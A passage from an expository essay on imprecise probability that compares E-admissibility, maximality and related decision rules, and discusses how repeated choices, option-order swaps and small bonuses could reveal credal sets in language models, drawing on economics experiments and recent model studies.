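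Adding mixtures to this menu would not remove the disagreement about {0.2, 0.8}. A mixture that puts weight x on the bet on E has expected utility 0.8 − 0.6x when q is 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.6x when q is 0.8. These add up to 1, so they cannot both be above 0.55, and maximality still permits the sure amount. E-admissibility still rejects it. Walley's result does not apply, because the credal set is not convex.

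How much this limit matters depends on whether a credal set with gaps can describe a real state of belief. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes that many authors assume convex sets, although the definition does not require them. If every credal set is convex, choices under maximality leave much less unidentified, but the boundary example of Schervish and colleagues shows that they still can't distinguish every pair of sets.

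### Arguments for E-admissibility

Levi argues for E-admissibility from the premise that an agent should choose an option only if it is the best on the menu by some probability function the agent takes seriously. The sure 0.45 is not best by any of these functions, although which bet beats it depends on the function. According to Schervish and colleagues, Savage had already defended a precursor of this rule for group decisions. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision rules, judges that E-admissibility has deeper roots in the theory of imprecise probability than maximality does.

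Pearce's theorem supports a second argument. Whether or not E occurs, an AI that takes the sure 0.45 gets 0.05 less than the coin toss would give on average. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore require mixing, which maximality violates. Under mixing, an agent that rejects the sure amount when the coin toss is available must also reject it when the coin toss is unavailable.

The argument is strongest if the agent can always randomise, but then the menu includes the coin toss, and maximality also rejects the sure amount. So the dispute is about an agent that cannot randomise. Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, finds it odd to reject an option because of how it performs on a larger menu when the agent has to choose from the smaller one.

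Another argument concerns irrelevant information. De Bock and de Cooman describe a doctor choosing between two treatments for a patient in a Brussels hospital. The doctor should not pay to learn the weather at the South Pole before choosing, because it has nothing to do with the patient's condition.

Suppose treatment A works if the patient has the condition and treatment B works if not. An AI's credal set contains two functions, which give the condition probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Both give stormy weather a probability of 0.5 and treat it as independent of the condition. For 0.05, the AI can check the weather and use A if it is stormy and B otherwise. Under either function, the expected utility of this plan is

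0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.45.

Treatment B is worth 0.8 under the first function and treatment A is worth 0.8 under the second, so one treatment is better than the plan under each function, and E-admissibility rejects the plan. But each treatment is worth only 0.2 under the other function, so neither is better than the plan under both, and maximality permits the plan. The numbers are the same as in the menu with the sure 0.45, with the weather in place of the coin. De Bock and de Cooman show that requiring agents never to pay for irrelevant information has strong consequences, and say this requirement might be used to argue for E-admissibility.

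Seidenfeld and colleagues also use independence to argue against requiring convex sets. If storms instead have probability 0.2 under the first function and 0.8 under the second, and are still independent of the condition under each, the weather plan works with probability 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 under both. Under each function, one of the treatments works with probability 0.8, so E-admissibility rejects the plan even if checking the weather is free.

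A convex credal set would have to include the average of the two functions. That average gives storms and the condition a probability of 0.5 each and a joint probability of (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34, whereas independence requires 0.25. Under the average, each treatment works half the time and the weather plan works 68% of the time. E-admissibility would then permit the AI to pay up to 0.18 for a weather report that is irrelevant under every original function.

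### Arguments for maximality

Schervish and colleagues describe Walley as apparently endorsing maximality. The rule's appeal is that it rejects an option only when a particular alternative has higher expected utility under every probability function in the credal set. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin call maximality a local rule because whether one option beats another does not depend on what else is on the menu.

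Bradley uses this to argue against E-admissibility. A diner who would accept steak from a menu of steak and fish, and also from a menu of steak and chicken, should accept it when all three are available. Bradley calls this condition union consistency. Maximality satisfies it, because if no alternative on either menu is always better than steak, none on the combined menu is.

In Bradley's example of a violation, one bet on a coin of unknown bias wins £10 on heads and loses £5 on tails, another does the reverse, and the third option is not to bet. The bets are larger-stakes versions of the two that a max–min agent could decline together. If h is the probability of heads, not betting is better than the first bet only when h is below 1/3, and better than the second only when h is above 2/3. E-admissibility therefore permits not betting when either bet is the only alternative, but rejects it when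 both are available.

A defender of E-admissibility can reply that the two pairwise permissions rest on incompatible probabilities, and that combining the menus exposes this. Nehring (2009) offers some support for this reply in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, arguing that an agent facing unknown probabilities should aim for robust choices, which depend on context and can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

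Bradley does not think maximality is a complete theory of rational choice, because it permits some options that look plainly unreasonable. Suppose one bet pays £1 if the next coin toss lands heads, and another pays a penny whatever happens, plus £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. If h is the chance of heads on each toss, their expected values in pounds are h and h¹⁰ + 0.01. With h = 0.5, the first is worth 50 pence and the second about 1.1 pence. But the second is worth more when h is below about 0.01 or above about 0.999, so maximality permits choosing it if the credal set for h runs from 0 to 1. E-admissibility permits it too, since there are only two options.

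Bradley concludes that avoiding options that some rival always beats is necessary for rational choice but not sufficient. On this view, an agent need not be happy to take an option just because it survives this test. An observer can accept this and still use maximality to interpret choices. Any stricter rule that never permits an option some rival always beats permits only options that maximality also permits, so every credal set compatible with a choice under that rule is also compatible with it under maximality.

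The traditional argument from sure losses does not favour either side. Schervish and colleagues prove that under both rules, no finite combination of favourable bets can guarantee a loss. Each favourable bet has a positive expected value under every function in the credal set, so their sum does too, and a sum with a positive expected value cannot lose in every state.

This protection does not extend to bets that the rules only permit. An AI with a credal set of [0.2, 0.8] may buy a ticket on E at 0.4, because the ticket is worth at least that much under some function in the set, and later sell it at 0.3, because it is worth no more than that under another. The AI then loses 0.1 whether or not E occurs. Inertia would prevent this, because the AI would buy only if the ticket were worth more than 0.4 under every function and sell only if it were worth less than 0.3 under every function. But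 the AI's choices would then depend on which option counts as the status quo, which an observer may not know.

Some rules fall between E-admissibility and maximality. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, let the probability function that supports an option differ from rival to rival, but limit how far apart these functions can be. In the menu with the sure 0.45, the closest supporting values of q are 0.45 against the bet on E and 0.55 against the bet that E won't occur. If we measure distance by the difference in q, the rule permits the sure amount only when the limit is at least 0.1. The rule is E-admissibility when the limit is 0 and maximality when the limit is large enough. An observer who saw an AI take the sure amount could therefore bound this limit as well as the credal set.

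### Experiments on language models

No published experiment appears to have computed the credal sets compatible with a language model's choices. *Revealed Rationality* said in August 2026 that even exact revealed-preference tests of subjective expected utility appeared not to have been run on language-model data. It proposed examining the priors consistent with a model's choices once the model passes such a test.

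The closest choice data come from Ellsberg-style experiments, which compare bets with known and unknown probabilities. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 red and black balls in unspecified proportions. Drawing red won the same prize from either urn. Most models chose the known urn almost every time, a much stronger preference than people typically show.

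A model with a single credence of 0.4 in drawing red from the unknown urn would also choose the known one, so this preference does not by itself reveal a credal set. Under E-admissibility or maximality, the choice implies only that some probability function in the model's credal set gives red a probability of at most 0.5. The preference may also reflect more than belief. Two of the models, Qwen3-4B and a reasoning version of Olmo3-7B, preferred the known urn less strongly when the researchers steered them towards sadness, even though the information about the urns was the same.

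A stronger test would offer the model a choice between a 45% chance of a prize and a bet on red, and a separate choice between the same 45% chance and a bet on black, with the same prize each time. If the model took the 45% chance both times, no single credence could explain it. The experimenter could then put both bets and the 45% chance on one menu, and later add the option of tossing a coin to choose between the bets. The table shows when each rule allows the model to take the 45% chance.

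| Rule | Both pairs | Three options | Three options and the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | No | No | No |
| E-admissibility | If some q ≤ 0.45 and some q ≥ 0.55 | No | No |
| Maximality | If some q ≤ 0.45 and some q ≥ 0.55 | Under the same condition | No |

A model that chose the 45% chance in both pairs and again from the menu of three would violate E-admissibility but not maximality. A model that chose it in both pairs but picked another option from the menu of three would satisfy both rules, because maximality permits choosing the 45% chance but doesn't require it.

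*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) fits a statistical model to choices by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The language models sorted insurance claims and chose among gambles on Ellsberg-style urns, with varying amounts of randomness in how they generated answers. The statistical model estimates how closely choices follow expected utility, from complete indifference to always choosing the best option. It could estimate this well, but the choices provided little information for distinguishing beliefs from utilities.

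The method requires a single number for the value of each option, so it cannot recover a credal set under Levi's theory. Helzner notes that two options that Levi's theory permits may be incomparable instead of equally good, which puts the theory "outside the framework entirely". If an AI did have a credal set and followed E-admissibility, someone fitting this kind of model could mistake its varied choices for low sensitivity to expected utility.

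Another line of work builds credal sets directly instead of inferring them from choices. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) trains several small add-ons to one fixed language model. The add-ons assign different probabilities to the candidate answers, and these probabilities together define a convex credal set. The system commits to an answer when a rule called interval dominance eliminates all the others.

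Interval dominance rejects an option if its highest expected utility is below the lowest expected utility of some other option. This rule is even more permissive than maximality. Suppose q runs from 0.2 to 0.8. A bet worth q then has values from 0.2 to 0.8, and the same bet plus a bonus of 0.1 has values from 0.3 to 0.9. Because these ranges overlap, interval dominance permits the bet without the bonus, even though the bet with the bonus is better by 0.1 under every probability function. An observer would therefore learn even less from a choice under this rule. A useful experiment would compare a credal set built from the add-ons with the sets that the same system's bets allow under each rule.

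Inconsistent probability reports are not a substitute for such an experiment. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of related events in stock returns and calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee at those odds. The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to about 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2.

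A model with a credal set could produce such conflicts by reporting a different member each time. If it gave E a probability of 0.7 and not-E a probability of 0.6, a bettor could sell it half a ticket on each for 0.65 in total and pay out only 0.5. The two reports imply values of 0.7 and 0.4 for q, which might both belong to its credal set. But a model with a single credence of 0.55 and an error of 0.15 in each report could give the same answers.

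## Repeated answers to the same menu

A single choice does not show whether an AI rejected the other options, but an observer can ask a language model the same question many times, each in a fresh context, and count the answers. If the answers vary, the model may treat more than one option as permissible. It may also have made mistakes, or reached different credences in different runs.

### What the frequencies imply

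Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, work out what an observer can learn from choice frequencies without knowing how an agent picks among the options it permits. They consider a large population in which each person chooses once. Each person assigns every option a range of utilities and may choose any option unless its highest utility is below another option's lowest, a rule called interval dominance.

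Beresteanu and Rigotti extend the method to Bewley's theory, which compares options under one probability function at a time. The argument assumes only that each option chosen is one the agent permits, so it also works for E-admissibility.

We can treat the runs of a language model as the population. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) note in *Identifying Behavioral Types* that models of this kind can also describe one decision-maker whose state changes over time.

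For each set S of options, let θ_S be the share of runs that permit exactly the options in S. A run that permits only options from some group A has to pick from A. For every group A, therefore,

Σ θ_S, summed over every S contained in A, ≤ the frequency of picks from A.

Beresteanu and Rigotti prove that these inequalities together give sharp bounds.

Suppose a model picks option a in 60% of runs and option b in 40%. The share of runs that permit only a is at most 0.6, and the share that permit only b is at most 0.4. The share that permit both is

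θ_ab = 1 − θ_a − θ_b,

which can be anything from 0 to 1. Perhaps 60% of runs permit only a and 40% permit only b. Or perhaps every run permits both, and the model happens to pick a more often.

With three options, the inequalities for pairs matter as well. If the frequencies of a, b and c are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the inequalities for single options allow θ_a = 0.5, θ_b = 0.3 and θ_ab = 0.2. But then no run would permit c, although the model picks it 20% of the time. The inequality for the pair a and b, θ_a + θ_b + θ_ab ≤ 0.8, excludes this case.

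Knowing how the model picks would narrow the possible shares but not determine them. If the model picks a and b equally often in runs that permit both, the 40% frequency of b means that θ_b + 0.5θ_ab = 0.4, so θ_ab is between 0 and 0.8. Kops and colleagues prove that one menu can't determine the shares when there are more types of run than options, and here there are three types and two options.

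An observer may also have only a rough idea of how the model picks. Epstein and Patel (2026) study this case for a related problem in *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, and find that the identified set shrinks as the analyst becomes more confident about the unobserved process. In our example, if the model picks a in 45% to 55% of the runs that permit both, θ_ab can be at most 0.4/0.45, or about 0.89.

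### Swapping the order of the options

None of these calculations rules out θ_ab = 0. To rule it out, the observer needs to vary something that affects the model's picks without affecting which options it permits. Economists call such a variable an instrument, and the order of the options is a natural candidate.

Suppose the prompts so far listed a first. When the observer lists b first, the model picks a in 30% of runs and b in 70%. A run that permits only a would pick a in either order, so the share of such runs is at most 0.3, the lower of the two frequencies of a. The share that permit only b is likewise at most 0.4. At least

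1 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.3

of the runs must therefore permit both. The identified set for θ_ab is [0.3, 1]. The lower end is possible if runs that permit both always pick whichever option comes first.

In general, the lower bound on θ_ab is the change in frequency that the swap produces. With 100 runs in each order, a change of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.07, so a cautious observer might claim only that θ_ab is at least 0.17. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and the swap reverses that answer, the change is 1 and both answers are permitted in every run.

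Beresteanu and Rigotti apply this method to two 2018 races for the Supreme Court of Ohio, using votes from Lorain County. The ballot did not state the candidates' parties, and the order of the names varied by precinct. In the race between Donnelly and Baldwin, Donnelly's estimated share of the vote was 67.5% where Donnelly was listed first and 64.9% elsewhere. At most 64.9% of these voters preferred Donnelly and at most 32.5% preferred Baldwin, so at least 2.6% could not rank them. In the other race, Stewart's share was 58.0% where Stewart was listed first and 54.7% elsewhere, so at least 3.3% could not rank the candidates.

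About a quarter of the people who went to the polls skipped these races. If we assume they all skipped because they could not rank the candidates, the minimum for the Donnelly race becomes 0.247 + 0.753 × 0.026, or about 27% of everyone who turned out. Nearly all of that figure comes from the assumption about abstention.

The method can also allow for an imperfect instrument. Suppose the share of runs that permit only a might be up to 0.1 below its average in one of the orders, and likewise for the share that permit only b. The bound on θ_ab then falls from 0.3 to 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1.

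### Does order affect only the pick?

Recent evidence on language models partly supports this assumption. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) shuffled the options and compared the answers of models that responded in a single step without reasoning. It also scored each option separately, so order could not matter. With 20 options, the three best-scoring options held 99.9% of Qwen3-8B's probability on 83% of questions in one dataset and 93% in another. Order mostly affected which of these few options the model chose, and shuffling changed the answer more often when the model was uncertain.

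The order of the options may hardly matter when one is clearly right. In *Maya a1* (2026), gemma4-31b classified short items with at least 96.6% accuracy. Rotating the options changed its answer on 1 of 106 items in one set, 2 of 82 in another and none of 58 in a third. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found position bias when the options were nearly identical.

The direction of order bias can depend on how a question is worded. According to *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), order effects were mostly small, but GPT-5 mini favoured the option listed last by 23.3 percentage points in yes-or-no questions and the option listed first by 15.8 points in open restatements. We would expect this if order settled choices the model had left open, but the result does not rule out an effect on the model's beliefs.

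Longer menus are a problem for the assumption that order affects only which permitted option a model picks. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models shifted towards early options as the list grew, and their answers depended less and less on where the correct option was. A model that gives little weight to the end of a list may not consider an option there that it would otherwise have permitted, or even preferred.

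*CCD-Bench* (2025) found negligible position effects when 17 models chose among ten responses to each of 2,182 value dilemmas. But it pooled the models, so opposite biases could have cancelled out. *SCOPE* (2025) found opposite biases in older models, with the ChatGPT and LLaMA series favouring the first of four options and Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favouring the last.

The assumption is therefore most believable for short menus, and an observer can check it for a given model. One check is to include menus where one option is clearly better. If swapping the order of the options still moves the choice frequencies by 5 points, the observer might lower the bound from 0.3 to 0.25. Another check is to ask for the model's probability under both orders. A shift in the reported probability would suggest that the order had changed the model's belief, perhaps because it took the first option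 as the one the user favours.

### A tie or a credal set

A run that permits both options may still have a precise belief. Suppose bet a pays 1 unit of utility if an event E occurs, and bet b pays 1 unit if it doesn't. An AI with a credence of exactly 0.5 in E permits both because it is indifferent between them. An AI with a credal set of [0.3, 0.7] for E also permits both, but because some of its probability functions favour a and others favour b.

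Philosophers separate these cases with the small improvement test, which *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) uses to distinguish indifference from incommensurability. As in the three-outcome example, a small bonus on one option breaks a tie. The table shows how a bonus of 0.02 affects the two bets.

| Belief about E | No bonus | 0.02 added to a | 0.02 added to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence of 0.5 | Either | a | b |
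| Credal set [0.3, 0.7] | Either | Either | Either |
| Credal set [0.5, 0.7] | Either | a | Either |

The last row shows why the observer should try the bonus on each option in turn. This credal set permits b only because it includes 0.5, where the bets tie, so a bonus on a makes a the only permitted choice. Both options remain permitted if the bonus is on b, because b is then best at 0.5 and a is still best at 0.7.

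Larger bonuses can measure the credal set. If q is the lowest probability of E in the set, the AI stops permitting b when the bonus on a exceeds 1 − 2q. For the set [0.3, 0.7], that threshold is 0.4. If an AI sometimes picks b when the bonus is 0.3 but rejects it when the bonus is 0.5, its lowest probability is between 0.25 and 0.35. Bonuses on b bound the highest probability in the same way.

One pick of b is enough to establish the upper limit of 0.35, but the lower limit of 0.25 depends on the model rejecting b, which an observer can only infer from never seeing b picked. If the model picks b at least 10% of the time when it permits b, the chance of 29 runs without b is less than 5%. But if the model always picks the first option when it permits both, runs with a listed first would never reveal that it permits b.

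A bonus can make an option less popular. Beresteanu and Rigotti point out that if people can't rank two options before or after one is improved, the theory allows more of them to choose the other after the improvement. An AI with the credal set [0.3, 0.7] could pick option a in 60% of runs without the bonus and 50% with it.

### Random error around one credence

The bound of 0.3 on θ_ab also assumes that the model never picks an option it rejects. Without that assumption, a single credence can explain both sets of frequencies. Let d be the expected utility of a minus that of b, and suppose that

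ln(odds of picking a) = βd + κ when a is first, and βd − κ when b is first.

β measures how closely the model follows its expected utilities, and κ measures how strongly it favors the option listed first. The frequencies of 60% and 30% give log odds of 0.405 and −0.847. Their average is βd = −0.221, and half their difference is κ = 0.626. With β = 10, d is −0.022, and since d = 2c − 1, the credence c in E is 0.489. In every run, b is the only option the model's expected utilities permit, but the model makes so many mistakes that it picks option a 45% of the time on average.

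A bonus of 0.02 on a would raise how often the AI chooses a from 60% to about 65% of runs when a is listed first, and from 30% to about 34% when b is listed first. A bonus of 0.1 would raise the two frequencies to about 80% and 54%. An AI that was exactly indifferent and made no mistakes would instead choose a in every run with either bonus.

If the frequency of option a stays flat or falls over a range of bonuses, this error model is wrong. A smooth rise is less informative, because an AI with a credal set might also pick option a more often as the bonus grows. The theory does not restrict how such an AI picks.

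As a second comparison, the observer can repeat the test with an event whose probability is given as 0.5 in the prompt. We assume that the AI adopts this probability and that its tendency to make mistakes stays the same.

| Explanation | Bonus of 0.02 on a, probability of E unknown | Same bonus, probability stated as 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tie, no mistakes | Always a | Always a |
| One credence near 0.5, with mistakes | a slightly more often | a slightly more often |
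| Credal set around 0.5, no mistakes | Either | Always a |

If an AI's answers to the same menu vary much more when the probability is unknown than when it is known, random error of a fixed size can't be the whole explanation. But the AI would show the same pattern if it had a precise credence in each run that differed between runs, unless the observer starts each repetition from the same saved reasoning.

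### People who leave the choice to chance

Economists have used a similar comparison with people. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) gave students at Maastricht University 21 choices between two urns. Students won €15 if the ball drawn was the colour they had picked beforehand. Urn A held 100 red and black balls in a stated mix, which changed by five balls from one choice to the next, so its chance of winning ran from 100% to 0%. Urn B always held 100 balls in an unknown mix. Students could also say they were indifferent, and a fair random device then chose the urn.

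Someone with a credence of 0.4 in winning from urn B is indifferent between the urns only when urn A offers a 40% chance, so they should use the random device at most once. The same is true under the maxmin rule. If the lowest prior is 0.33, urn B is worth a 33% chance, and the random device is worth the average of that and urn A's chance. This average is never higher than the better urn's chance, and equals it only when urn A also offers 33%.

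However, a person with priors from 0.33 to 0.47 can't rank the urns when urn A offers 35%, 40% or 45%, and may use the random device all three times. If they do so because they consider both urns permissible, the three choices show that their lowest probability is at most 0.35 and their highest is at least 0.45.

Cettolin and Riedl ran two more experiments with new participants. One replaced urn B with a sure €7.50, so that every probability was known. The other raised the prize for urn B to €20. The table leaves out people who made plainly inferior choices when urn A guaranteed a win or a loss.

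| Alternative to urn A | People analysed | Used the random device at least twice |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown urn, €15 prize | 35 | 48% |
| Sure €7.50 | 40 | 10% |
| Unknown urn, €20 prize | 38 | about 60% |

If mistakes between similar options had caused the repeated use of the random device, repeated use should also have been common with the sure €7.50. Cettolin and Riedl used a separate set of lotteries to estimate how strongly participants tended to treat nearby probabilities as the same. This tendency was strong enough to explain the choices of only 3 of the 17 people who used the device repeatedly.

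The larger prize is a substantial bonus on urn B. For someone who values money linearly, it multiplies the value of urn B by 4/3, so priors from 0.33 to 0.47 become equivalent to chances from 0.44 to about 0.63 of winning €15. That person should now be unable to rank the urns when urn A offers a chance of winning between 45% and 60%. People used the device significantly more often at 55% and 60% than in the original experiment. Average use rose from 2.1 to 2.6 choices, but the increase was not statistically significant.

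Some people may simply like to randomise. Some theories of complete preferences, more general than maxmin, allow a person to prefer a mixture of the two urns to either one. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) added an experiment to separate this taste from incomplete preferences by measuring how much people would pay to randomise. It assumed that someone with complete preferences who repeatedly chose to randomise would pay something for it. Again, about half of the participants in the original task made choices that standard complete preferences could not explain. About half of these participants behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, and about a third as if they had a taste for randomising. The rest fitted both explanations. Clear evidence of incompleteness therefore covers only about a quarter of all participants.

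In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) avoid relying on willingness to pay. Their subjects bet on which of two shapes was larger. For each bet, subjects stated the winning probability, either exactly or as a range, at which they would swap it for a lottery with the same prize. They could also randomise between the two bets. Someone with a single credence gives two exact numbers that add up to 1, and randomises only if both are 0.5. Many answers fitted this pattern. Those that didn't were often incompatible even with a very general class of complete preferences that includes a taste for hedging. For example, someone might give a range of 0.45 to 0.55 for both bets and then randomise equally between them. The same people gave such answers for some pairs of shapes but not others, so an AI might have a precise credence in one event and an imprecise one in another.

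### Bonuses and language models

Nobody appears to have published a small-bonus test of a language model's beliefs. The nearest result is in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, where researchers gradually changed one portfolio into another. The models' log odds of choosing the changing portfolio moved smoothly and in a consistent direction, as the error model predicts. But adding a clearly inferior third portfolio changed the odds between the original two, which cannot happen in the simplest form of the error model, where the odds depend only on the two options compared. The study examined preferences among portfolios, so it does not show how models would respond if they had to judge the probabilities themselves.

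In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), a model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but choosing 3 also brings a period of human oversight or shutdown, with a length between 0 and 10. Varying the length in small steps shows how the model trades points against oversight or shutdown. An experimenter could adapt these prompts to bets by holding the bets fixed and varying a bonus in points.

Asking a model directly whether it can rank the options is simpler, but the answers may be unreliable. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models answer "Equal" or "Depends" when choosing between two actions in a moral dilemma. "Equal" roughly matches a tie and "Depends" an unsettled choice, though a model may answer "Depends" because the description left something out.

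Models may also fail to use such an answer when they should. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave two models a person's ranking of single foods and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. The models almost never said when the ranking did not settle the question, although they answered every matched question correctly when the ranking did settle it. The questions were about someone else's preferences, but the results suggest that a model's definite answer is weak evidence that it has ranked the options.
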